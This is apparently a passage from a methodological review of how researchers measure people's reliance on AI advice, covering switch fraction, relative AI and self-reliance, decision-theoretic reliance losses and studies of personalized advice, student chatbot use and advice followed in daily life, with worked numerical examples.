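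Some pilots suggested that the system show recommendations only after they had made their own decision. One compared this to a captain who keeps his preference to himself until the first officer has spoken. For users with this training, a recommender that waits for the user's plan could be a practical product as well as an experimental design.

### Assistants that revise their own advice

Some newer assistants combine criticism and recommendation in a discussion. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents one for predicting an applicant's chance of admission to graduate school. The user and the AI each give an estimate and state how much each aspect of the application, such as grades or research ability, contributes to it. They then discuss the aspects they disagree on, and both can revise their views.

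An exploratory experiment compared this assistant with a conventional recommender that explained its advice and with people working alone. It used difficult cases, on which people and the AI were each right only about half the time. People were more accurate and relied on the AI more appropriately when they discussed cases with the assistant than when they used the conventional recommender.

Measuring influence is harder when the advice can change. Suppose a user puts an applicant's chance at 40%, the AI says 70%, and both settle on 55%. The user's weight of advice is 0.5 if the researcher uses the AI's first estimate and 1 if they use its last. If the AI instead lowers its estimate to 40%, the two end up agreeing even though the user's estimate never changed.

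The user's own first estimate is a more stable baseline. Her estimate moves 15 points in the first example and doesn't move in the second, whichever of the AI's estimates the researcher considers. Her ratings of each aspect can also show changes that cancel out in the total, such as when she gives research more credit and grades less by the same amount.

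## Telling warranted from unwarranted reliance

An assistant that changes many decisions may be improving them or making them worse. Plan deviation, suggestion adoption and switch fraction can't tell which, because they compare the user's choice with a plan or with the AI's advice, not with the right answer.

Suppose two groups of doctors answer yes-or-no questions about scans. They give a first answer, see the AI's answer and then give a final one. In each group, the first answer differs from the AI's on 30 scans. The AI is right on 20 of these and wrong on 10, and each group switches to the AI's answer 15 times.

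| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor switched | 12 | 6 |
| AI right, doctor kept the first answer | 8 | 14 |
| AI wrong, doctor switched | 3 | 9 |
| AI wrong, doctor kept the first answer | 7 | 1 |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |
| Right final answers, out of 30 | 19 | 7 |

There are only two possible answers, so a doctor who disagrees with the AI is right whenever the AI is wrong. Both groups therefore started with 10 right answers. The advice raised Group 1's total to 19 and lowered Group 2's to 7, but the switch fraction is the same for both groups.

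### Good and bad switches

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, replace the switch fraction with two figures. They define over-reliance as giving up a correct first answer for incorrect advice, and under-reliance as keeping an incorrect first answer despite correct advice. *Relative AI reliance* measures how well users avoid under-reliance, and *relative self-reliance* measures how well they avoid over-reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which in words are

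$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases where the user was wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept}}{\text{cases where the user was right and the AI wrong}}$$

Group 1 scores 12/20 (0.6) on relative AI reliance and 7/10 (0.7) on relative self-reliance. Group 2 scores 6/20 (0.3) and 1/10 (0.1) on the same measures.

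If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, the two figures determine the switch fraction *s*:

$$s = q \times \text{relative AI reliance} + (1-q)\,(1 - \text{relative self-reliance})$$

Here *q* is two thirds, and both pairs of figures give 0.5. A doctor who tossed a coin after every disagreement would score 0.5 on each measure, which also gives 0.5. Anyone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong has figures that add up to 1. Group 1's add up to 1.3, so its doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Group 2's add up to 0.4, so its doctors did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

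Looking at only one of the figures can make an assistant seem better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case (by 0.3% to 32.9%, 99% confidence interval). But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation (by 1.0% to 24.6%, 95% confidence interval). The examples may have led people to follow the AI more often whether its advice was right or wrong.

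A combined score has the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised one such score, appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice. People rejected 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, also not a significant difference. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If most advice is right, the score can rise simply because people follow all advice more often. For example, if an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, appropriate reliance rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points.

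Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both require the user's first answer, given before the advice. If a study of yes-or-no decisions lacks that answer, a researcher can estimate both figures from a no-AI control group, using the acceptance rates that Berger and colleagues infer. The acceptance rate for correct advice corresponds to relative AI reliance, and the rate for incorrect advice corresponds to 1 minus relative self-reliance.

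### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe three views on how to label them.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance |
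| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
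| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |

The *traditional view* ignores the user's first answer. If the advice and the final answer are both wrong, this counts as over-reliance, even if the user had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. This view suits studies that never recorded a first answer. The two error rates that Ma and colleagues calculated for their news-sorting assistants also follow this view.

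Schemmer and colleagues introduced the *appropriateness view*. They leave out the four combinations in which the user's first answer and the advice agree. If the user then keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she abandons an answer the AI confirmed, they doubt that "reliance" is the right word. They also think it matters ethically whether an AI's advice led someone to make a mistake or the person would have made it alone.

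In the *dominance view*, Cabitza and colleagues label all eight combinations by whether the result was good or bad for the decision. Their terms can mislead readers who know the other views. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means that a user gave up a wrong answer for correct advice, which Schemmer and colleagues call correct AI reliance and regard as what a user should do.

The choice of view can change the results a great deal. Suppose Group 1 also read 70 scans on which its first answers matched the AI's, with both right on 60 and both wrong on 10, and kept all 70 answers. Under the appropriateness view, its over-reliance is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Under the traditional view, it is 13 of the 20 scans that the AI got wrong, or 65%, because the 10 shared mistakes also count. Under-reliance falls from 8 out of 20 (40%) under the appropriateness view to 8 out of 80 (10%) under the traditional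 view. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis add a third version of over-reliance, which divides the bad switches by all initial disagreements and gives 3 out of 30, or 10%. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a reported "over-reliance of 30%".

None of the three views works well when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia, the AI suggests bronchitis and the patient has heart failure. Whether the doctor switches to bronchitis or stays with pneumonia, the record shows a wrong first answer, wrong advice and a wrong final answer. The researcher should report such cases separately.

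### What researchers have measured

In an April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

| Measure | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
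| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy when user and AI first disagreed | 5 |
| AI's effect on accuracy | About 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

These counts don't describe the whole field, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Those measures are probably more common elsewhere. The list does support their complaint that researchers pay more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance. An assistant can look good in such research just because people ignore it, since a user who never takes advice can't switch to a wrong answer.

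Nearly all the studies recorded a first answer, so they could have calculated most of the measures in the table. Their participants are a bigger limitation. Twenty studies recruited lay people, mostly online workers, and about 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to what the participants knew. Someone paid to judge hotel reviews for a stranger has little reason to check the advice, and may rely on it more than a hotel manager would. Seven studies also simulated the AI.

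The review is a good guide to which measures exist but an unreliable source for their formulas. It inverts the formula for weight of advice, dividing the distance from the first estimate to the advice by the distance from the first estimate to the final one. An investor who moved a quarter of the way towards a forecast would score 4 instead of 0.25.

### Relying too often, or on the wrong advice

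A group can make too many bad switches and still rely on the AI too little. Group 1 got 19 of its 30 disagreements right, but would have got 20 right by always following the AI. That suggests its doctors should have relied on the AI more, but their three bad switches look like over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues resolve this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

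Their measure of how often people follow the AI, the *reliance level*, is the switch fraction stated as a probability. They then compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's first answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the better expected result. Four scores go into the comparison:

- The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following the user's first answer, whichever is better.
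- The *rational benchmark* is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who chooses case by case.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real user did.
- The *behavioural performance* is the real user's score.

With *R*<sub>0</sub>, *R*, *R<sup>m</sup>* and *B* for these scores, in that order, the two losses are

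$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R-R^m}{R-R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m-B}{R-R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Both losses are divided by the most anyone could gain by combining the user's answers with the AI's.

For the 30 disagreements, the baseline is 20 right answers. If the ideal decision-maker always knows who is right, the benchmark is 30. With only 15 switches, she does best by switching only when the AI is right. She then gets those 15 right and keeps the 10 correct first answers, for a total of 25. Reliance loss is (30 − 25)/10, or 0.5, for both groups. Discrimination loss is (25 − 19)/10, or 0.6, for Group 1 and (25 − 7)/10, or 1.8, for Group 2.

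But no doctor could always know who is right, so this benchmark is too demanding. Suppose she can tell only whether a scan is ordinary or unusual. In 15 disagreements about ordinary scans, the AI is right 13 times. In 15 about unusual scans, it is right 7 times and she is right the other 8. Her best rule is to follow the AI on ordinary scans and her own judgment on unusual ones, which gives 13 + 8 = 21 right answers.

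| Right answers, out of 30 | Ideal doctor always knows who is right | Ideal doctor knows only the type of scan |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 20 | 20 |
| Rational benchmark | 30 | 21 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, 15 switches | 25 | 21 |
| Answers lost by switching at the wrong rate | 5 | 0 |
| Answers lost by poor discrimination, Group 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Answers lost by poor discrimination, Group 2 | 18 | 14 |

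With the more realistic benchmark, both groups switched exactly as often as they should have, and all their losses came from switching in the wrong cases. The result depends heavily on how much the researcher assumes a user could have known. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two versions. One treats every case as unique, which amounts to hindsight and sets an upper limit. The other groups similar cases and finds the best rule for each group, which sets a lower limit.

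Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on it. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss came from poor discrimination between cases where they should and should not have followed it. Hindsight inflates that loss, but Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions also held when they grouped cases. Designers would therefore do more good by helping users recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong than by lowering their general trust in it, which would gain almost nothing.

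Their reanalysis of an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people looked for fake hotel reviews, showed that the AI was so much better than the participants that following it every time beat nearly everything they actually did. Even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers. Such a study can't show much about whether people combine their own judgment with an AI's, because doing so would add almost nothing.

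This approach also accounts for how serious a mistake is. If the AI has a 52% chance of being right and the user 48%, rejecting the advice is barely a mistake. If the chances are 95% and 5%, it is a serious one, but relative AI reliance counts both rejections the same way whenever the AI turns out to be right. The researcher can also penalize a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm. However, the method needs enough data to estimate who is likely to be right in each type of case. It also allows only two choices in a disagreement, the user's first answer or the AI's, so it does not cover physicians who adapt the advice, as some did in the sepsis experiment.

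### Correcting for chance

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) offer a larger set of measures and apply it to four medical studies. They criticise Guo and colleagues for leaving out the rejection of wrong advice. The reliance level alone does leave this out, but reliance loss and discrimination loss together include the loss from accepting wrong suggestions that the ideal decision-maker would have rejected.

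Their *influence index* measures how far users moved towards the AI's answers, whether or not those answers were right. It is the chance-corrected agreement between users' final answers and the AI's, minus the chance-corrected agreement between users' first answers and the AI's. The correction works much like the one in Cohen's kappa. If chance-corrected agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the index is 0.15.

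Two odds ratios describe the mistakes. *Automation bias* compares the odds of giving up a correct answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping the correct answer. *Self-anchoring bias* compares the odds of rejecting correct advice with the odds of accepting it. The odds are calculated over all decisions, including those where the user and the AI agreed from the start. With 100 scans in total, automation bias is 0.41 for Group 1 and 9.8 for Group 2, and self-anchoring bias is 0.64 for Group 1 and 2.6 for Group 2.

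Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios to relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance partly because the ratios use the whole sample, which they expect to make estimates more precise. This advantage is doubtful, because in the additional cases the user never had to choose between her own answer and the AI's, so those cases contain no information about how she makes that choice. They still change the result. If Group 2 had read 1,000 scans with the same 30 disagreements, its automation bias would be 9.1 instead of 9.8. Campagner and colleagues also state that an automation bias of 1 corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 0, but by the formula in the paper it corresponds to 0.5, where users accept wrong advice as often as they reject it.

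*Appropriate reliance*, in this framework, is the share of all decisions in which the user responded well to the advice. It includes some cases where user and AI agreed. If both were right, the response counts as good only if the user became more confident, and if both were wrong, only if she kept her answer but became less confident or changed it to the right one. *Appropriate influence* then compares this share with what chance would produce:

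$$\text{appropriate influence} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{appropriate reliance}}{1 - \text{appropriate reliance expected by chance}}$$

If appropriate reliance is 50% and chance would give 40%, appropriate influence is 1 − 0.5/0.6, or 0.17. A negative value means users did worse than chance.

In the four studies, doctors looked for lesions or signs of bleeding and inflammation in endoscopy videos, fractures in X-rays, abnormal heartbeats in ECG traces and knee injuries in MRI scans. All the doctors answered before they saw the AI's output.

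| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Odds of an error without AI, divided by odds with AI | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |

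The MRI column shows why it helps to measure both biases. The radiologists were almost never misled by wrong advice, but they also rejected most of the correct advice. The AI hardly influenced them and hardly reduced their errors. Yet their final answers agreed with the AI's 71% of the time, almost the same as the 72% in the X-ray study, where the influence index was highest.

In the X-ray study, the AI halved the surgeons' odds of an error, and both biases were low, so the surgeons usually accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Yet their appropriate influence was −0.22, which is worse than chance. The rule about confidence probably explains this. According to the published percentages, the AI was right and the surgeon was right both before and after its advice in about half of the decisions or more. These decisions counted as appropriate only if the surgeon's confidence rose,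 which was impossible for a surgeon already at 6 on the six-point scale. A negative score may therefore mean that the AI correctly confirmed the judgments of confident experts. The figures are also very uncertain, because there were only seven surgeons with 12 images each.

### Decisions with no correct answer

All of these measures need a right answer, or at least a score for every choice, and a portfolio has neither. Its later returns can't serve as the score, because a reckless portfolio can do well in a lucky year. Raees and Papangelis point out that the text a language model generates often has no fixed correct version either, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for it.

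Experts could rate the choices, as the sepsis specialists did. For the investor, several financial advisers could rate her plan, the AI's suggestion and her final portfolio from 1 to 7, without knowing which is which. The ratings can then replace right answers in the decision-theoretic framework. If two investors reject an AI portfolio rated 6 and keep their own plans, rated 5 and 3, they end up with portfolios rated 1 point and 3 points below the AI's. Advisers can also give credit for a portfolio that differs from both the plan and the suggestion, which a count of matches can't do.

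The ratings are less reliable the more the advisers disagree, so the paper should report how much they differed. If they typically disagree by 2 points about the same portfolio, an average improvement of half a point from a few investors means little. The advisers may also share the AI's assumptions. If both learned from the same textbooks, a user who follows the AI will score well even where the textbooks are wrong for her. And the advisers know only what the researcher told them about her. If an investor avoids property funds because her job already depends on the housing market, advisers who don't know this may mistake her sound choice for a gap in her portfolio.

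Researchers can avoid depending on anyone's taste by using *dominated options*. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. Suppose two funds hold the same shares and differ only in their fees, 0.1% and 0.5% a year. On $10,000, the expensive fund costs $40 more each year. If an investor planned to buy the cheap fund and the AI persuaded her to buy the expensive one, she over-relied, whatever her goals. If she planned to buy the expensive fund and rejected the AI's suggestion to switch, she under-relied. With enough such pairs, the researcher can calculate relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance as usual.

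However, few real decisions contain such a pair, and a competent AI will rarely recommend the worse option. The researcher usually has to plant the bad advice, which means misleading participants and telling them afterwards. The test also covers only one skill. Someone who checks fees carefully may still let an AI persuade her to put half her savings into technology companies, and testing her with a dominated option won't show whether that was wise. Funds that look identical can also differ in tax treatment or in how easily the user can sell them, so the researcher has to check that the supposedly worse fund is worse for that user.

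The remaining option is to judge whether relying on the AI was reasonable given what the user knew. Fok and Weld distinguish *outcome-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether following it was a good policy at the time. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of difficult scans, an AI is right about 90%, and nothing on a particular scan suggests that the AI has made a mistake. She follows the AI's advice, and it is wrong. This is over-reliance when graded by outcome, even though following the AI was the right policy. Schemmer and colleagues similarly point out that when the AI's errors follow no pattern and users can't detect any of them, users do best by always following whichever is more accurate on average, themselves or the AI.

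In the doctor's example, the 70% and the 90% come from past cases. The investor has no such record, so the researcher has to look at what the investor could have checked. If the AI described a fund as low-risk and the fund's page showed that it had lost 40% of its value in a year, she could have found the mistake with one click. If the AI based its argument on a forecast about Asian economies, she could hardly have tested the forecast in an afternoon. The website's records can show whether she opened the page, but not whether she understood it.

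Someone still has to decide how much checking is reasonable, and the answer will be different for a $200 decision than for a pension. This approach can also treat complete deference as warranted, since a user who always copies a superior AI without checking its advice is following a good policy in terms of expected accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a definition of overreliance that would include some of these users, because it covers delegating a decision when doing so is undesirable as well as accepting a wrong output. They apply the concern to life choices and ethical judgments, where uncritical agreement with a language model can affect a person's identity and autonomy. But whether someone should have made a choice herself is a moral question on which raters may disagree, so a study that scores it should publish its rating instructions and how often the raters agreed.

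## Influence that the final choice does not show

Suppose an investor writes down four funds, reads an AI's critique and buys those four in the amounts she planned. Plan deviation is zero, and so is every other score that compares her plan with her purchases. The critique may still have made her more confident in her plan, kept her from looking at other funds or given her new reasons for buying the same ones. It may also affect next year's purchases, which she makes without the AI. Suggestion adoption misses these effects too, because it only counts matches between the AI's suggestions and her purchases.

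### Confidence, search and reasons

Confidence ratings taken before and after the AI's output show a change, but a control group must also give two ratings to show how much of that change the AI caused. If average confidence rises from 60 to 75 out of 100 with the critique and from 60 to 65 without it, the critique added 10 points. Someone who starts at 98 can hardly report more confidence, so it helps to also record something that depends on confidence, such as how much of the $10,000 the investor holds back for later.

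An AI can also weaken a commitment. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a trial by Soh and colleagues in which students, and later a national online sample, spent ten days reflecting on their careers. Some talked with a GPT-4o agent, while others completed the same activities in a plain journal. The agent users ended the programme less committed to their career plans. Nobody had to choose a career during the ten days, so counting final choices would not have shown this effect.

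The fund study measured search by the number of funds people inspected. Counting the funds the AI named separately from those it didn't is more informative. Suppose an AI names four of 31 funds, and users open those four and eight others. A control group that doesn't see the AI's list opens 20 funds, including three on the list. Users with the AI looked at 8 of the 27 unnamed funds (30%), and the control group looked at 17 (63%).

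An advisor can change a user's reasons without changing her choice. One way to detect this is to have the user divide 100 points among her reasons before and after the advice. Suppose she first gives 50 points to low fees, 30 to past returns and 20 to regional spread, and later gives 20, 20 and 60. By the formula used for the share of money moved, 40% of the weight has shifted, although she buys the same fund. The change could matter later, because she is now less likely to sell the fund if it raises its fees. Here too, a control group should divide the points twice.

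### What people think of the AI, notice and do

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separately measured how people regarded an AI, whether they felt its influence and how their decisions changed. They recruited 240 American adults with stock-market experience. Each participant ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The companies were real and comparably attractive, so no ranking was objectively correct.

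The researchers assigned the AI a ranking to argue for in advance, rotating through all six possible orders. They also varied two kinds of personalization. With *style-based* personalization, the AI matched its manner to the participant's personality. With *context-based* personalization, it connected its arguments to facts such as the participant's job, income, household and values. The company information and the sequence of arguments stayed the same.

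The study measured movement towards the AI as the drop in distance between the participant's ranking and the AI's. The distance is the total number of places the companies would have to move to turn one ranking into the other. Swapping the top two companies gives a distance of 2, and the largest possible distance is 4. A participant who starts at 4 and ends at 2 has moved 2 towards the AI.

| Outcome | Without context-based personalization | With it |
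|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted the AI's performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Liked the AI (1–5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Average rise in confidence (points out of 100) | 8.4 | 5.8 |

Context-based personalization changed people's rankings and made them feel more influenced, but none of the seven ratings of the AI changed significantly. A company that asked users only whether they trusted or liked the AI would have missed these effects. Style-based personalization had no significant effect on decisions once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

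The ratings could still have changed a little. In an exploratory analysis, Rahman and colleagues ruled out differences of more than 0.4 standard deviations for six of the seven ratings, but not for likeability. The effect on felt influence was only 0.41 standard deviations, so a somewhat smaller effect on trust could have gone undetected.

The extra influence of context-based personalization appeared in participants' rankings of the companies but not in their ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they were to invest in each one. Ratings of the AI's first choice rose relative to its last choice by 27.4 points without this personalization and 27.6 points with it. The choices were also hypothetical. Among people who received neither kind of personalization, 26.7% changed their ranking, but the study had no group without AI, so we can't tell how many would have done so anyway.

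Rahman and colleagues also report that people who started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it but considered it less correct. They interpret this as people moving despite their scepticism. That may be true, but the people who moved could also be different from the people who doubted the ranking. Suppose ten people start far from the AI's ranking. Six are persuaded and rate it 6 out of 7, while four stay put and rate it 3. On average the group has moved a long way and its rating is only 4.8, but nobody followed advice they doubted. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers would have to compare each person's movement with that person's rating.

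People who started closer to the AI's ranking gained more confidence. Thirty-five participants agreed with the AI from the start. Unless the conversation moved them away from the AI's ranking, greater confidence was one of the few effects it could have on them.

The participants evidently noticed the personalization, since they rated the AI's advice as much more tailored to their situation (5.57 against 3.39 out of 7). They still changed their rankings. But the study can't show whether noticing made them more resistant, because the researchers didn't compare them with people who received the same arguments without noticing the personalization.

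### Conversations with no recorded plan

In an ordinary chat, the user may form her plan as she talks, and the AI gives its advice in pieces. No single point in the log therefore separates her view before the advice from her view after it.

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, tried to measure reliance from such logs. In autumn 2023, students at an American university could ask ChatGPT-4 for help with quiz questions in science, mathematics, economics and public health. The researchers collected 315 conversations from 182 students, where a conversation covered one student and one question. They asked four yes-or-no questions about each:

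1. Was ChatGPT factually correct?
2. Did it address what the student had asked?
3. Did the student follow it?
4. Was the student's quiz answer right?

Teaching assistants graded the quiz answers, and GPT-4o used the log to answer the first three questions. Human experts labelled 30 conversations, gave GPT-4o three to five of them as examples, and compared its labels with their own on the rest. Agreement was above 85%, but the check covered at most 27 conversations, so the figure is uncertain.

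By these labels, students followed ChatGPT in 52% of the conversations. In the two most common outcomes, they followed correct, relevant advice and reached either a wrong answer (66 conversations) or a right one (65).

Zheng and colleagues deliberately left out the student's first answer, because someone who is still learning may not have one. This makes the method usable in ordinary chats, but "followed" then covers both students who learned something and students who already knew it. They acknowledge in their instructions to GPT-4o that following is usually "hard to identify" without the student's thinking process.

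In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a student asked ChatGPT for the formula that relates heat to entropy, and it correctly replied that the formula is heat divided by temperature. The student answered 100/20 instead of 100/293, apparently because they used the temperature in Celsius rather than kelvin. Zheng and colleagues classify this as following the advice but failing to apply it, yet their explanation beneath the example says the student did not follow it. Either description is defensible, so a coding guide needs a rule for advice that a user takes up but misapplies.

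One study concludes that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, partly because ignoring correct advice and failing was more common than following wrong advice and failing. But ChatGPT was wrong in only 56 conversations, so students had few chances to follow bad advice. They followed it in 30 of those conversations (54%), compared with 131 of the 212 (62%) in which ChatGPT was correct and relevant. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, so the labels are little evidence that students could tell good advice from bad. These students were also new to ChatGPT, so the percentages are weak evidence about students now.

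A log can show who first mentioned each option. Suppose the investor buys four funds after a chat. She had raised two of them before the AI discussed them, the AI introduced the third, and the fourth never came up. Counting every fund the AI discussed gives a suggestion adoption of 75%, but counting only those it introduced gives 25%. Even the 25% is uncertain, since she may have had the third fund in mind without saying so. Recording her provisional choice before the chat would help, but it has the same drawbacks as any stated plan.

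### Advice followed in daily life

Laboratory studies usually end when the participant submits a choice. Outside the laboratory, a researcher can record what users intend to do (*stated intention*), what they later say they did (*reported action*) and what an independent record shows they did (*verified action*).

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) collected the first two in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a study mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. A representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Participants rated their intention to follow the advice straight after the conversation and reported two to three weeks later whether they had followed it.

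Of those who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% reported following its advice, including 62% of those with the most severe problems. These rates are high for a single conversation, but 59.5% of the control group, who had only talked about hobbies, also reported following the chatbot's advice. The 75.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the advice was. The gap of 16 percentage points doesn't measure influence either, because the two groups received advice about different things. Someone told to walk more may also have been planning to already. Estimating influence would require a control group of people with similar problems from whom the advice was hidden.

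The comparison between personalized and general advice is more informative because participants in both groups discussed the same kinds of problem. When GPT-4o had access to people's personal details, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. The difference is small and could reflect a change in what people did or in what they remembered and chose to report. In the long term, the advised participants' well-being did not improve more than the control group's.

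Records made at the time are better than memories from weeks later. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which participants logged their meals every day in a phone app, and the researchers compared the first week with the last. A meal log doesn't depend on users' opinions of whether they followed the advice. But users enter the meals themselves and can leave food out, so the log isn't fully verified. Shop receipts would independently confirm what they bought, though not what they ate.

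The three kinds of evidence can give very different results. In this invented example, an AI advises employees to pay more into their pensions:

| Evidence | Advised by the AI | No advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would pay more | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Later said they had | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Payroll records showed they had | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

Some people in both groups report an increase they never made. The advised group does this more often, perhaps because its members know which answer the researcher hopes for. A control group can't remove this error, because it differs between the groups. Payroll records remove it, but many actions leave no record. To check whether someone followed advice to apologise to a sister, for example, the researcher would have to ask the sister.

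### Decisions made after the advice ends

An AI advisor can keep influencing a user's decisions after the advice stops. To measure this, researchers take the advice away, give participants new decisions and compare those who used to have advice with those who never did. The new decisions should vary in how closely they resemble the old ones, because a user may remember an answer without having learned the principle behind it.

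*Algorithmic Advice* (Sinchaisri, 2026), a set of slides from a talk, compares two kinds of advice that are later taken away: *precise* advice, which names the action, such as "charge 35%", and *broad* advice, which gives the principle, such as charging just enough to cover the next stretch of road. Sinchaisri built a mathematical model in which users decide how much effort to put in, first with advice and then without it, and tested its predictions with a game about driving an electric car. Players chose where to stop and how much to charge. Traffic was uncertain, each stop added a fixed 30-minute delay, and running out of power carried a large penalty.

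He scored each round as

$$\text{performance} = \frac{\text{worst possible time} - \text{actual time}}{\text{worst possible time} - \text{best possible time}}$$

If the worst time is 500 minutes, the best is 200 and a player takes 260, the score is 240/300, or 0.8.

| Situation | Prediction of the model | Result of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Advice available | Precise advice works better | Precise advice worked better |
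| Advice gone, task nearly the same | Precise advice is still better | About equal |
| Advice gone, task moderately different | Broad advice can be better | Broad advice was better |
| Advice gone, task very different | Neither carries over well | About equal |

The first experiment had 102 participants. After the advice ended, 76% of the broad-advice group stayed with the best strategy, compared with 55% of the precise-advice group. If these percentages cover only people who had used that strategy while they had advice, the comparison may be biased towards broad advice, because fewer people comply with broad tips and those who do may already be better players. On the less familiar route, the broad-advice group only tended to perform better, so Sinchaisri ran a second experiment with 400 people to find out when this advantage appears. Broad advice again led to better results on a moderately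 changed route but not on an entirely new one. When the precise tips came with a one-sentence reason, the difference disappeared.

While the tips were on screen, players with broad advice also varied their charging more. Sinchaisri takes this as a sign that they explored more strategies, which would mean precise advice narrows the search. But people who obey a tip to charge 35% will all charge 35%, so obedience alone could produce the difference.

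Both experiments compared one kind of advice with another, and neither included a group that received no advice. They therefore can't show whether precise advice left players less capable than they would have been without it, or whether players only learned less from it than from broad advice.

Even advice that people reject can affect their later decisions. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, analysed comments from 247 players of a game about running a kitchen. After the chef left, an algorithm advised them to have the server cook two of the four burgers. This was the best strategy, but it seemed wrong because the server was slow. Some players ignored the tip for two rounds, got stuck, tried it and reached the fastest possible time. A count that stopped after the second round would have recorded no influence on them. Most of them probably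 would not have found the solution by themselves, since 19% of players with this tip reached the best time in the last round, compared with fewer than 1% of players without it.

Carry-over can also distort baselines. Tejeda and colleagues estimated people's unaided skill partly from how they classified pictures after a block with AI advice. If the advice had taught people something, it had already influenced those answers.

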